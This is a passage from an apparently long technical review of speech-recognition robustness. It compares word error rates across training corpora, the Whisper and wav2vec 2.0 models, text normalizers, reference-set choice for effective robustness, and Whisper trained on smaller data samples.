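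Decoding with a language model built from video transcripts lowered the LibriSpeech model's error rate on clean video from 28.5% to 21.5%, and the combined model's from 16.0% to 13.5%. This narrowed the gap between them from 12.5 points to 8.0, so about a third of the LibriSpeech model's deficit came from problems that text could fix, such as unfamiliar words and phrases. Even with the language model, the LibriSpeech model made more errors than the combined model did without it.

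The combined model did not need a language model trained on text from the test domain. With a general language model built from web pages in the Common Crawl archive, its error rate on clean video was 13.6%, almost the same as with one built from video transcripts. On the five public corpora, a single n-gram model from Common Crawl did slightly better on average than a separate n-gram model for each corpus (5.5% against 5.7%). This is useful in practice because operators often don't know in advance what kind of speech a recognizer will receive.

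### One hour of video

The researchers then fine-tuned the combined model on random samples of the video training data. The table gives greedy WER.

| Video used in training | Clean | Noisy | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 22.4 | 32.9 |
| 10 minutes | 15.5 | 21.6 | 31.3 |
| 1 hour | 14.0 | 19.2 | 28.3 |
| 10 hours | 12.6 | 17.8 | 27.2 |
| 100 hours | 12.4 | 17.4 | 26.8 |
| 5,000 hours, from scratch | 14.6 | 19.1 | 27.9 |

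One hour of fine-tuning data almost closed the gap with the 5,000-hour model. The fine-tuned model did better on clean video and was 0.1 and 0.4 points behind on the other two sets. With ten hours it was ahead on all three, and another 90 hours improved each result by less than half a point.

Starting from the combined model trained with added noise helped when there was very little video for fine-tuning. With ten minutes of video, this gave 30.4% error on the extreme set, compared with 31.3% when starting from the ordinary combined model. With ten hours or more, the two starting points gave about the same results, presumably because the fine-tuning data then contained enough real noise.

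The method needed more labelled video than the one hour used for fine-tuning. Likhomanenko and colleagues tuned all their models' settings on validation sets, and the video validation set has 14.4 hours of transcribed speech. A team with only one hour of transcripts would have to guess the learning rate and the other settings, though the same learning rate was best at every size.

It isn't clear what the model learned from that hour. The clips average 8.5 seconds, so an hour contains about 420 of them, which could include hundreds of speakers. But some of the gap may have closed because the model learned the spelling and style of Facebook's transcripts. The researchers fine-tuned only the two combined models, so the experiment can't show whether a LibriSpeech model would have needed more video to reach the same point. They also tested the fine-tuned models only on video, so they didn't measure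 whether accuracy fell on the original five corpora.

### Which public test set predicts video performance

Since most researchers have no private video corpus, Likhomanenko and colleagues looked for a public test set that could stand in for one. For each public test set, they fitted a straight line across models to predict average error on the three video sets from error on that public set. TED-LIUM was the best predictor, with the line accounting for 90% of the variation between models (r² = 0.9), and Common Voice was the worst (r² = 0.2).

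They then tried all seven public test sets at once. With seven predictors and only six models, an ordinary regression can fit any outcome perfectly, and theirs did. It gave slightly negative weights to LibriSpeech test-other and CallHome, which would mean that a model with more errors on those sets should have fewer on video. To get a more sensible answer they used the lasso, a regression that minimizes

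Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where yᵢ is the video error of model i, xᵢⱼ its error on test set j, wⱼ the weight of that test set and b a constant. The last term charges a price for every weight, set by λ, and drives the weights of dispensable predictors to exactly zero. Only TED-LIUM kept a significantly positive weight. LibriSpeech test-clean and the WSJ test set got zero.

Test-clean got a weight of zero because it added nothing once TED-LIUM was in the regression, but it still correlates with video performance. Across the six models' greedy results, test-clean alone gives an r² of about 0.87, against about 0.97 for TED-LIUM. Most of test-clean's correlation comes from the WSJ and Common Voice models, which did badly on nearly everything. Among the better models, test-clean is misleading. The LibriSpeech model had 2.7% error on test-clean and the TED model 12.4%, but on video the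 LibriSpeech model averaged 38.8% and the TED model 33.4%.

Because there are only six points, a single model can also change the ranking of the test sets. Common Voice looks like a poor predictor mainly because the model trained on it had a low error on the Common Voice test set (15.4%) and a very high error on video. Without that model, the greedy results give Common Voice an r² of about 0.8 instead of 0.2. Every corpus in the study has a model trained on it, so the regression results partly reflect which corpus produced the most unusual model. The researchers say that a larger study would give a more robust conclusion. Their advice to report results on several public datasets, including at least TED-LIUM, is safer than the ranking.

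### SpeechStew

In *SpeechStew*, Chan and colleagues (2021) pooled seven public corpora totaling 5,140 hours, adding AMI meetings and broadcast news to the five kinds of speech that Likhomanenko and colleagues had used. They mixed the data without reweighting or rebalancing and decoded without a separate language model. Error was 9.0% on AMI headset recordings, 4.7% on Switchboard, 8.3% on CallHome and 1.3% on WSJ. These results matched or came near the best published at the time, many of which had relied on strong language models.

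All those corpora were in the training pool, so the results show that one model can serve many known domains. To test a domain outside the pool, Chan and colleagues fine-tuned their model on CHiME-6, which has only about 40 hours of speech. It reached 38.9% error without a language model, close to the 38.6% of the best single acoustic model from the CHiME challenge, which was designed for that task and decoded with a language model. Facebook's combined model, with no CHiME-6 training, had 56.9% error. Because the Facebook model and Chan's differ in architecture and training pool, the 18-point gap between them is only a rough guide to how much in-domain speech helped, but it is consistent with the video results. On very noisy speech, training on a broad pool gives a good starting point, and in-domain data can still reduce error a lot.

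### Older recognizers gained less from pooling

Pooling corpora did not help every kind of recognizer. *Toward Cross-Domain Speech Recognition with End-to-End Models* (Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel, 2020) compared hybrid and end-to-end recognizers using a 1,282-hour set combined from four corpora: 318 hours of Switchboard phone calls, 453 of TED talks, 363 of LibriSpeech and 148 of broadcast news. A hybrid, such as Google's 2018 model, uses a separate language model to help turn its estimates of speech sounds into words, while an end-to-end model goes from audio to text in one network.

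The table compares an LSTM hybrid with an end-to-end model that outputs whole words. Each was trained either on the test set's own domain or on all the public corpora combined.

| Test set | Hybrid, own domain | Hybrid, pooled | End-to-end, own domain | End-to-end, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 18.3 | 18.3 | 22.4 | 18.5 |
| TED talks | 10.5 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 10.6 |
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 5.9 | 5.8 | 11.2 | 8.5 |
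| Broadcast news | 12.8 | 11.6 | 23.9 | 11.9 |

Roughly a thousand extra hours from other domains made no difference to the hybrid on phone calls and almost none on audiobooks, but improved it by about a point on TED talks and on broadcast news. To see how similar the corpora were, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to identify which corpus a fraction of a second of sound came from. With its longer window, the network was right 96.5% of the time. It most often mistook broadcast news for TED talks, the two domains where the hybrid had improved. The researchers concluded that hybrids benefit from extra data close to the test domain but cannot use data that is too different.

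The end-to-end models in the table improved on all four test sets, by 2.2 to 12.0 points, and so did two other end-to-end designs in the study. The largest gain was on broadcast news, which had the smallest training set. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that end-to-end models learn long-term features of speech, such as accent and speaking style, better than networks that process short slices of it.

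Text is another possible reason. An end-to-end model learns what English sentences look like from its training transcripts, so a pool with more transcripts also improves its knowledge of English. The hybrid in the table got that knowledge from separate language models suited to each test domain, which pooling the audio couldn't improve. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the pooled hybrid a language model trained only on the pool's transcripts, its error rose to 19.2% on phone calls, 11.1% on TED talks, 8.4% on audiobooks and 11.8% on news. These error rates are very close to the pooled end-to-end model's, which learned from the same text.

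The finding also doesn't measure robustness, because every test set in the table comes from a domain in the pool. Pooling had helped Google's hybrid a little on familiar voice search and a good deal on unseen phone calls, so small gains on familiar speech don't rule out larger ones elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues had one unseen test, 3,000 recordings of Skype conversations, but they report results on it only for pooled models. The pooled hybrid had 24.2% error with a language model built from phone transcripts and 25.2% with one built from the pool.

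In a last experiment, they trained an end-to-end model to predict the domain of a recording before transcribing it. It identified the domain correctly for 94% to nearly 100% of the test recordings, so a network trained on a mixture could still distinguish the sources of the audio. Its error rates stayed about the same as before. On the Skype recordings, they forced the model to start from a chosen label. The phone-call label gave the lowest error rate, 23.3%, but the labels for TED talks and broadcast news gave 23.6% and 23.8%, so even a wrong label made little difference.

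### Pooled public corpora on newer test sets

By 2025, so many public corpora had gone into training sets that researchers had trouble finding test data a model hadn't seen. In *DeCRED*, Polok, Kesiraju and colleagues (2025) therefore chose their training corpora in the manner of *SpeechStew* and held back four others for testing: AMI meetings, company earnings calls (Earnings-22), FLEURS and GigaSpeech. They trained on about 6,000 hours of phone calls, audiobooks, news, TED talks, parliamentary speeches and Common Voice.

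Their ordinary end-to-end model averaged 6.4% error on seven test sets from its training domains and 18.2% on the four unseen ones. Its error on AMI headset recordings was 24.8%, while Chan and colleagues, who had AMI in their training pool, reported 9.0% on the same kind of recording. The models and scoring differ, but a gap that wide suggests that much of the success of pooled training on public benchmarks comes from including each benchmark's own corpus in the pool.

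Polok and colleagues then changed how the model trained, leaving the data alone. Their recognizer has a decoder, a stack of eight layers that predicts each word fragment from the audio and the text so far, so it works partly as a language model. They attached an extra classifier two layers below the top and made it predict the same fragment during training:

L = 0.6 × L(final layer) + 0.4 × L(extra classifier)

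where each L on the right is the prediction error at that point in the decoder. (A further term, for the part of the network that processes the audio, was in both versions.) The average error on the unseen sets fell from 18.2% to 16.2%, with statistically significant gains on three of the four. The in-domain average fell only from 6.4% to 6.3%, and none of those differences was significant. Hours and breadth were the same in both versions, so a small part of robustness evidently depends on the training method.

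Because the pooled corpora differ in transcription style, Polok and colleagues ran all transcripts through the text-cleaning program written for Whisper. On WSJ, the medium-sized Whisper model had 9.4% error against the original transcripts and 3.2% against the cleaned ones. Its average error over the seven in-domain sets was 1.9 points higher than the pooled model's when both used original transcripts, and 1.0 point higher when both used cleaned ones.

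The order reversed on the four unseen sets, where Whisper averaged 11.7% against 16.2% for the improved pooled model. On AMI, the figures were 16.6% and 22.1%. Whisper has more than four times as many parameters, and the undisclosed web audio it was trained on may include some of the test recordings, so Polok and colleagues present it as a reference point, not a direct comparison.

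## Whisper against recognizers trained on LibriSpeech

The public pools described so far held at most about 6,000 hours of audio. OpenAI trained Whisper on more than a hundred times as much, all from the web, and used none of the training data from the corpora it tested the model on. OpenAI's *Introducing Whisper* (2022) claimed that the result "approaches human level robustness and accuracy" in English. Much of the evidence comes from a comparison with recognizers trained on LibriSpeech. That comparison matches models by LibriSpeech score, not by hours of training audio, so it shows a large difference in robustness but doesn't isolate the cause.

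### How OpenAI built Whisper

Radford and colleagues collected about 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet. About 117,000 hours are in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 hours pair foreign speech with an English translation. The remaining hours, roughly 438,000, are English speech with English text, about 450 times the LibriSpeech training set.

Many transcripts on the web are the output of other speech recognizers. Radford and colleagues wanted Whisper to learn from human writing, so they wrote rules to detect machine output. For example, they removed transcripts entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case, and text from sources that never used commas. They used a separate program to identify the spoken language and dropped recordings whose transcripts were in a different language. If the transcript was in English, however, they kept the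 pair as translation data. They also removed near-duplicate transcripts.

After training a first model, Whisper's developers calculated its error rate on each source of training data and inspected the sources by hand, starting with large ones that had high error rates. They found transcripts that covered only part of the audio, transcripts that were misaligned with it, and machine-generated captions that the filtering rules had missed.

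"Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision", the Whisper paper, says it filtered the training transcripts because variety in the audio can make a model robust, while variety in transcript quality brings no similar benefit. The paper includes no Whisper model trained on the unfiltered data, so how much the filters helped is unknown.

OpenAI chose a standard encoder-decoder Transformer for Whisper so that any improvement would not come from a new architecture. Whisper takes in audio 30 seconds at a time, as a spectrogram that records the strength of 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. The encoder converts the spectrogram into an internal representation. The decoder then writes the transcript one word fragment at a time, using the encoder's output and the text so far, which can include text from the previous 30 seconds. OpenAI released five sizes, from 39 million to 1.55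 billion parameters.

The first Whisper models went through the data only two or three times, and Radford and colleagues relied on the diversity of the recordings instead of adding noise, masking or other augmentation. They later trained a second version of the largest model, Large V2, for 2.5 times as long and with SpecAugment, the masking method that Google's researchers had used. The headline results come from V2, but augmentation doesn't explain them, because with greedy decoding the original large model averaged 12.9% error on the 13 English test sets discussed below and V2 averaged 12.8%.

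Whisper also had one short round of fine-tuning. Web transcripts often name the speaker, so early models added speaker names that were nearly always wrong. Further training on the transcripts without such labels stopped this. Those transcripts came from Whisper's own web data, so the tests remained zero-shot.

### What a human score on LibriSpeech measures

The human error rate of 5.83% on test-clean comes from *Deep Speech 2*. Baidu's researchers paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to transcribe clips of about five seconds. The workers could replay a clip as often as they liked and spent an average of 27 seconds on each transcription. Two workers transcribed each clip and only the better transcript counted, so a typical single worker would have scored worse than 5.83%. However, the workers were not professional transcribers. On test-other, the same procedure gave an error rate of 12.69%,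 slightly lower than the 13.25% of Baidu's recognizer.

Baidu's recognizer had trained on 11,940 hours of speech, including the whole LibriSpeech training set. Since it already beat the human transcribers on test-clean, Baidu's researchers suspected that a general recognizer had little room to improve on clean read speech without adapting to the domain. Seven years later, the lowest word error rate on test-clean was 1.4%, about 73% below Baidu's result. Baidu's researchers had estimated that errors in the existing reference transcripts rarely exceeded 1%. If that holds for test-clean, a recognizer scoring 1.4% is close to the point where most of its measured errors are mistakes in the reference.

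Radford and colleagues treat these human and machine scores as measures of different abilities, since only the machines had been trained on LibriSpeech. Some of what a network learns from that training helps only on LibriSpeech. In earlier work on images, Radford and other colleagues fine-tuned a model on ImageNet. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2%, but its average accuracy on seven other datasets containing the same kinds of object did not improve.

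The argument leads to a prediction. A recognizer with broad training and no tuning on LibriSpeech should be more like the human: unremarkable on test-clean by the standards of tuned machines, but much better than they are on everything else. (People do have training data, of course. They have listened to many voices in many rooms for decades, which is broad experience, though not experience of this corpus.)

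Whisper's performance fits the first half of the prediction. Its error rate on test-clean is 2.7% with greedy decoding and 2.5% with a more thorough search, which is about the level of the best tuned systems in mid-2019. That is half of Baidu's error rate, so a general recognizer did have room to improve on clean read speech.

### Equal on test-clean, far apart elsewhere

To test the second half, Radford and colleagues picked a version of Facebook's wav2vec 2.0, the LibriSpeech-trained model whose test-clean score was closest to Whisper's. They decoded both models greedily and ran the output through Whisper's text-cleaning program. The table gives each model's WER and Whisper's advantage, first in percentage points and then as a relative reduction. Artie is a subset of Common Voice, and FLEURS is a set of read sentences.

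| Test set | Whisper Large V2 | wav2vec 2.0 | Difference (points) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Artie | 6.2 | 24.5 | 18.3 | 74.7 |
| Common Voice | 9.0 | 29.9 | 20.9 | 69.9 |
| FLEURS (English) | 4.4 | 14.6 | 10.2 | 69.9 |
| TED-LIUM | 4.0 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 61.9 |
| CHiME-6 | 25.5 | 65.8 | 40.3 | 61.2 |
| VoxPopuli (English) | 7.3 | 17.9 | 10.6 | 59.2 |
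| CORAAL | 16.2 | 35.6 | 19.4 | 54.5 |
| AMI, headset | 16.9 | 37.0 | 20.1 | 54.3 |
| Switchboard | 13.8 | 28.3 | 14.5 | 51.2 |
| CallHome | 17.6 | 34.8 | 17.2 | 49.4 |
| WSJ | 3.9 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 49.4 |
| AMI, distant | 36.4 | 67.6 | 31.2 | 46.2 |
| LibriSpeech test-other | 5.2 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 16.1 |
| Average without test-clean | 12.8 | 29.3 | 16.5 | 55.2 |

The 55.2% is the mean of the 13 relative reductions in error rate. The average error rate itself falls by 56.3%, from 29.3% to 12.8%. The two figures are close, but they weight the test sets differently. In the mean of reductions, WSJ counts as much as the distant AMI recordings, although Whisper's advantage is 3.8 percentage points on WSJ and 31.2 on distant AMI. The mean also includes some speech more than once, since Artie overlaps with Common Voice and the two AMI sets contain the same meetings.

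The smallest reduction, 16.1%, is on test-other, which is also audiobooks but with harder speakers, so wav2vec 2.0 is still in-domain there. Without test-other, the mean reduction rises to 58.5%. Even on WSJ, which is newspaper articles read aloud and the corpus most like LibriSpeech, the reduction is about half. Wav2vec 2.0 therefore generalized well from its audiobook training to harder audiobook speakers, but much less well to read news.

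Whisper's error rate varies widely between test sets. It got a quarter of the words wrong on CHiME-6 and more than a third wrong on AMI recordings made with a distant microphone.

### Which wav2vec 2.0 model this was

Wav2vec 2.0 is both a network and a method for training it. In pre-training, which requires no transcripts, the network learns to identify the content of hidden stretches of audio from among several candidates. Fine-tuning on transcribed speech then turns the network into a recognizer. Versions of wav2vec 2.0 differ mainly in the audio used for pre-training.

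Radford and colleagues list five wav2vec 2.0 checkpoints (saved models) in their appendix. The one in their comparison is wav2vec2-large-960h, the only checkpoint in their full results with the same error rates on all 14 test sets. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues state in *Wav2Vec2-Large-960h* that they pre-trained and fine-tuned it on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, so it had been trained only on audiobooks. It is a clear example of training on one domain, but a weak baseline, because several other checkpoints in the same results had lower error rates outside LibriSpeech.

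The next table compares some of these with Whisper. The averages cover the same 13 test sets and are calculated from the error rates that Radford and colleagues published for greedy decoding.

| Model | Training audio | test-clean | Average of 13 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | LibriSpeech only | 2.7 | 29.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | LibriSpeech and about 60,000 hours of audiobooks without transcripts | 1.8 | 23.0 |
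| wav2vec 2.0 large, "robust" | Several kinds of audio without transcripts, then LibriSpeech | 2.6 | 23.7 |
| Nvidia Conformer-CTC large | A mixture of corpora, including LibriSpeech | 2.1 | 12.0 |
| Whisper tiny | Web audio | 7.6 | 25.4 |
| Whisper small | Web audio | 3.4 | 14.8 |
| Whisper Large V2 | Web audio | 2.7 | 12.8 |

The self-trained version roughly shows the effect of training on more hours of one kind of speech. PyTorch's *WAV2VEC2_ASR_LARGE_LV60K_960H* describes a related model, pre-trained on 60,000 hours from Libri-Light, a collection of untranscribed LibriVox audiobooks. The self-trained version also learned from machine-made transcripts of such audio. It had about sixty times as much audio as the LibriSpeech-only model, and its average error was 6.3 points lower. Its test-clean error was also a third lower, so the extra audiobooks improved accuracy in general. It was the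 best of the 12 LibriSpeech-tuned models outside test-clean, but its average error was still 10.2 points above Whisper's.

The "robust" version is closer to a test of breadth. Its pre-training added phone calls and volunteers' recordings to the untranscribed audiobooks, and it was then fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. Its error on test-clean was about the same as the LibriSpeech-only model's (2.6% against 2.7%), but its average error on the other test sets was 5.6 points lower. Telephone speech improved especially, with error falling from 34.8% to 23.4% on CallHome and from 28.3% to 19.8% on Switchboard. However, this model also had many more hours of audio than the LibriSpeech-only one, and its pre-training data included phone calls, so this comparison also can't separate the effects of hours, breadth and resemblance to the tests.

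The Nvidia model's results are the hardest to reconcile with a simple account in which robustness comes from web-scale data. Trained on a mixture of corpora similar to *SpeechStew*'s, the model averaged 12.0%, slightly better than Whisper. It did much better than Whisper on Switchboard (8.2% against 13.8%), CallHome (11.3% against 17.6%) and WSJ (2.1% against 3.9%), but worse on FLEURS (8.2% against 4.4%), CHiME-6 (30.5% against 25.5%) and distant AMI. If the mixture was like *SpeechStew*'s, it included training data from several of these test corpora, which would make the model's average partly an in-domain score.

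Radford and colleagues also tested the models on seven sets of long recordings, including podcasts, company earnings calls and segments of *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert*. The average word error rate was 27.8% for the LibriSpeech-only wav2vec 2.0 model, 13.8% for the Nvidia model and 10.1% for Whisper. Whisper had a lower error rate than the Nvidia model on all seven sets.

Part of Whisper's lead comes from how the programs handle long audio. On the CORAAL interviews, the Nvidia model had a lower word error rate than Whisper on short clips (13.5% to 16.2%) but a higher one on the full recordings (25.1% to 19.6%). Still, training on a mixture of corpora closed most of the gap between the LibriSpeech model and Whisper. If that mixture was close in size to *SpeechStew*'s 5,140 hours, it was a small fraction of Whisper's training data.

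### The smallest Whisper model

Whisper tiny, which has 39 million parameters, had an error of 6.7% on test-clean using a more thorough search than greedy decoding. Every LibriSpeech-trained model in the comparison did better. On other datasets, however, Radford and colleagues describe it as roughly competitive with the best of those models. With the same search, it averaged 22.9% over the 13 other sets, against 23.0% for the self-trained wav2vec 2.0 model decoded greedily. Whisper tiny averaged 25.4% when it was also decoded greedily, so the parity depends partly on the search.

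A fairer comparison for Whisper tiny is a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on only 100 hours of LibriSpeech, which had a 6.0% error rate on test-clean but averaged 40.7% on other datasets. Whisper tiny, trained on web audio, had about the same error rate on audiobooks but made far fewer errors on other speech, even at its small size.

Model size also can't be the main reason for Whisper's results. Large V2 has nearly five times as many parameters as wav2vec 2.0 large, which has about 317 million. But Whisper small has only 244 million, and its error rate on datasets other than LibriSpeech averaged 14.8%, about half that of the LibriSpeech-only wav2vec 2.0 model.

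### Human listeners

To compare the models with a person, Radford and colleagues had one listener, labelled "Alec" on their chart and presumably Alec Radford himself, transcribe audio from LibriSpeech, Common Voice, CHiME-6 and TED-LIUM. They plotted the average error on the last three corpora against the error on LibriSpeech's dev-clean, a development set similar to test-clean. LibriSpeech-trained models that matched or beat him on dev-clean made about twice as many errors as he did on the other three corpora. The curve through the Whisper models passed within the 95% confidence interval of his results.

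This is good evidence that broad training produces human-like behavior under a change of domain, but it rests on one listener, Radford. He works on speech recognition and may have been more careful than most people, or more familiar with these corpora. The confidence interval covers uncertainty about his score but not the variation between people.

In the second comparison, Radford and colleagues tested Whisper against five paid transcription services on 25 recordings from Kincaid46, a collection that a blogger had assembled to compare such services. The recordings included broadcasts, telephone and internet calls, and meetings. Four of the services used only human transcribers, and the fifth used computer assistance. The computer-assisted service had the lowest error rate, 1.15 percentage points below Whisper's, and the human-only services were better than Whisper by a fraction of a point.

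These recordings are easier for Whisper than CHiME-6 or AMI's distant-microphone recordings, in which no professional took part. They are also public web material, like Whisper's training data. "Close to human" is therefore a fair description of Whisper on ordinary broadcasts and calls, but the claim is untested for noisy rooms.

### Noise added to audiobooks

In another experiment, Radford and colleagues added noise to test-clean itself, keeping the speakers and books the same. They compared Whisper with 14 other models, of which 12 were pre-trained or fine-tuned on LibriSpeech and two were Nvidia models trained on mixtures of data. They tested two kinds of noise: white noise, which is a steady hiss, and the indistinct chatter of a crowded pub.

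The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech with the power of the added noise. At 40 decibels the speech is ten thousand times as powerful as the noise, at 10 decibels ten times, and at 0 decibels the two are equal. At 40 decibels many of the LibriSpeech models beat Whisper, as one would expect on their own test set, and the Nvidia models did best. As the noise grew, Whisper's error rose more slowly than the others'. In pub noise, Whisper had the lowest error once the ratio fell below 10 decibels. The second-best model with little noise was tuned only on LibriSpeech, and it deteriorated even faster than the Nvidia models.

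Whisper had no simulated noise in its first round of training, so its resistance to pub noise presumably comes from real noise in web recordings. The test doesn't show that web audio is necessary, though. Google's researchers had more than halved a narrow model's error on noisy dictation with simulated noise alone, and a LibriSpeech model trained the same way might have stayed much closer to Whisper on the pub noise test. Such training would not have helped with unfamiliar accents or conversation.

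### The decoder

The wav2vec 2.0 model in the main comparison predicts letters for each slice of audio and has no language model. Whisper's decoder has learned from the text of all its training transcripts, which can help it choose between words that sound alike. Part of Whisper's advantage may therefore come from a better model of English. Radford and colleagues suspect this too, but they don't know how much of the benefit comes from the encoder and how much from the decoder. They suggest testing this by training Whisper without its decoder, or by adding a language model to an existing encoder such as wav2vec 2.0.

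Published error rates give some indirect evidence about the decoder's role in robustness. Facebook's s2t-large model, an encoder-decoder Transformer like Whisper but trained on LibriSpeech, had 3.3% error on test-clean and averaged 38.3% on the 13 other sets. A smaller wav2vec 2.0 model with no decoder also had 3.3% error on test-clean and averaged 33.1% on the others. A decoder trained on audiobooks evidently did not protect against errors on other speech. The wav2vec 2.0 model was pre-trained, however, so this isn't a clean comparison of decoders. The Nvidia model, which also has no decoder like Whisper's, had a much lower average of 12.0%.

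These results make it unlikely that the decoder's design explains the gap, but the text it learned from may explain part of it. In Facebook's experiments on social media video, a language model built from video transcripts closed about a third of the gap between the LibriSpeech model and the model trained on five corpora. Text could account for a similar share of Whisper's advantage. If so, Whisper benefits from more varied vocabulary and phrasing, which a LibriSpeech-trained recognizer could partly get from text alone.

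The decoder also has drawbacks. Larger Whisper models made steadily fewer hearing errors, such as confusing similar-sounding words. Many of the remaining errors, especially in long recordings, are ones a human listener would not make. The model may repeat a phrase over and over, skip the first or last words of a segment, or produce text unrelated to the audio. Average WER does not distinguish these errors from ordinary mishearings.

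### Transcript style and the text normalizer

A model trained on LibriSpeech learns to write words as LibriSpeech does, while Whisper learned to write as people do on the web, with digits, capitals and punctuation. A text-cleaning program called a normalizer is meant to remove such differences before scoring. It barely changes the scores of a model tested on the corpus it was trained on. Baevski and colleagues measured 2.8% on test-clean and 6.3% on test-other without normalizing their model's output, and 2.7% and 6.2% with it. Normalizing changes Whisper's scores a great deal, as Polok and colleagues' results on WSJ showed.

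Radford and colleagues wrote the normalizer while looking at Whisper's mistakes, so they checked it against one written independently for FairSpeech, a research project on racial disparities in speech recognition. On most datasets, the two normalizers gave similar results for Whisper and for the other models. On WSJ, CallHome and Switchboard, Whisper's normalizer lowered Whisper's error significantly more than the FairSpeech one did. The FairSpeech normalizer counted "you're" as an error where the reference had "you are", and it did not match "$68 million" with "sixty-eight million dollars".

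Treating those pairs as equal is reasonable, since the recognizer got the words right, but it means the choice of program affects the size of Whisper's lead on three of the 13 sets. The reductions on those three (49.4% to 51.2%) are below the average, and without them the mean reduction rises slightly to 56.8%. Transcript style can therefore explain very little of the overall difference, at least with a normalizer applied.

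### The problem with a single reference set

A further objection to the method is that the choice of reference test set alone can change which models appear more robust. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues showed this for image classifiers in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned images, and tested all of them on ImageNetV2. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the reference test set, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the reference set was drawn from YFCC.

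A model tends to do poorly on a reference set that doesn't match its training data. Its low score there leads to a low prediction for the shifted test, which the model then easily beats. So each group gets credit for robustness whenever the reference set comes from the other group's domain.

Their remedy is to predict from two reference sets at once, one for each kind of training data:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

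where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two reference sets, w₁, w₂ and b are fitted constants, and expit converts a logit back to an accuracy. Effective robustness is still the actual accuracy minus the predicted one, but the prediction now comes from a plane instead of a line. They fitted the plane to models trained on each dataset and to models trained on mixtures of the two.

Adding a second reference removed most of the apparent gains. Models trained on LAION, a larger web collection of captioned images, averaged 5.96 points of effective robustness over four shifted tests with ImageNet as the only reference, and zero with two references. For YFCC models, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The second reference also made the prediction much more accurate. On ImageNet-R, the set of drawings and other renditions, the single reference accounted for 22% of the variation between models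 in the LAION comparison, and the pair accounted for 98%.

Shi and colleagues' objection applies to the Whisper comparison, because test-clean is in-domain for all the LibriSpeech models but, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, not for Whisper. The published error rates allow the comparison to be repeated with a different reference. The table below shows logit lines fitted to the 12 LibriSpeech-trained models, first with test-clean as the reference and then with TED-LIUM. Each line predicts the average WER on the 11 sets that remain after removing TED-LIUM and both LibriSpeech sets.

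| Reference set | Fit of the line (r²) | Predicted WER for Whisper Large V2 | Actual WER | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 0.51 | 35.3 | 14.3 | 21.0 |
| TED-LIUM | 0.94 | 14.5 | 14.3 | 0.2 |

With TED-LIUM as the reference, nearly all of Whisper's effective robustness disappears. Whisper had 4.0% error on TED-LIUM and no LibriSpeech model had less than 7.4%, so the line has to extend well beyond the models that define it, and the exact value depends on the scale. A straight line through the raw error rates predicts 18.3% error and gives 4.0 points of effective robustness. Whichever scale is used, the result is a small fraction of the 21 points obtained with test-clean.

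Whisper may still be more robust despite the result in the second row. TED-LIUM is out-of-domain for the LibriSpeech models, so their scores on it already include the drop in accuracy from moving beyond audiobooks. It is probably close to in-domain for Whisper, since talks are common on the web. By the reasoning of Shi and colleagues, using TED-LIUM as the reference favors the LibriSpeech models as unfairly as using test-clean favors Whisper. The two rows show that "effective robustness" measured from test-clean partly reflects how much LibriSpeech models gain from being tested on in-domain data.

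The proper two-reference calculation isn't possible for Whisper because it needs a test set drawn from each model's training data, and OpenAI has not published the web audio. Shi and colleagues also assume that the two reference sets are fairly similar to each other compared with the shifted tests, which is doubtful for audiobooks and general web audio. They add that the shifted tests may be more familiar to web-trained models. Their experiments cover only images.

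On each of the 12 test sets that didn't come from LibriSpeech, Whisper Large V2 made fewer errors than any of the 12 LibriSpeech-trained models. Its average error rate across all 13 sets was 12.8%, compared with 23.0% for the best of those models. This large advantage in accuracy on unfamiliar corpora can be measured without a reference set, whether or not it should be called robustness.

The cause of Whisper's greater robustness is less certain. Whisper was trained on several hundred times as many hours of audio as LibriSpeech contains, with many more kinds of recording and a wider range of text. Radford and colleagues never trained a version on data that matched one dataset in hours and the other in breadth. They also left fine-tuning for future work. They did train Whisper on smaller samples of its own data, which at least changes the hours while keeping the mix of sources roughly the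 same.

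## Whisper trained on smaller samples of its own data

To test how much the amount of training audio mattered, Radford and colleagues trained versions of the medium-sized Whisper model, which has 769 million parameters, on 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% of the training data and compared them with the same model trained on all of it.

### Six sizes of training set

A large network can memorize a small dataset if it trains on the data enough times. To limit this, the researchers used early stopping, which means that for each dataset size they kept the version of the network that did best on validation data. Stopping early leaves the weights unsettled because the learning rate has not yet shrunk to zero. To reduce this effect, the researchers tested a running average of the weights, in which each training step counts for 0.01%.

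The first column of the table counts audio in every language. The second estimates the English part, assuming that English speech with English text made up 64% of each sample, as it does in the full dataset. English WER is an average over 12 test sets. The last column is an average over the languages in both Whisper's training data and FLEURS, the set of read sentences.

| Hours, all languages | English hours (approx.) | English WER | Fall per doubling of hours (points) | Multilingual WER |
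|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 2,200 | 30.5 | | 92.4 |
| 6,811 | 4,400 | 19.6 | 10.9 | 72.7 |
| 13,621 | 8,800 | 14.4 | 5.2 | 56.6 |
| 27,243 | 17,500 | 12.3 | 2.1 | 45.0 |
| 54,486 | 35,000 | 10.9 | 1.4 | 36.4 |
| 681,070 | 438,000 | 9.9 | 0.27 | 29.2 |

The last step multiplies the hours of training data by 12.5, about 3.6 doublings, but the English error falls by only 1.0 point. That is 0.27 points per doubling, compared with 10.9 for the first doubling.

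The paper fits no curve to the English results, but they lie close to a simple one:

WER ≈ 9.9 + 20.6 × (3,405 / H)

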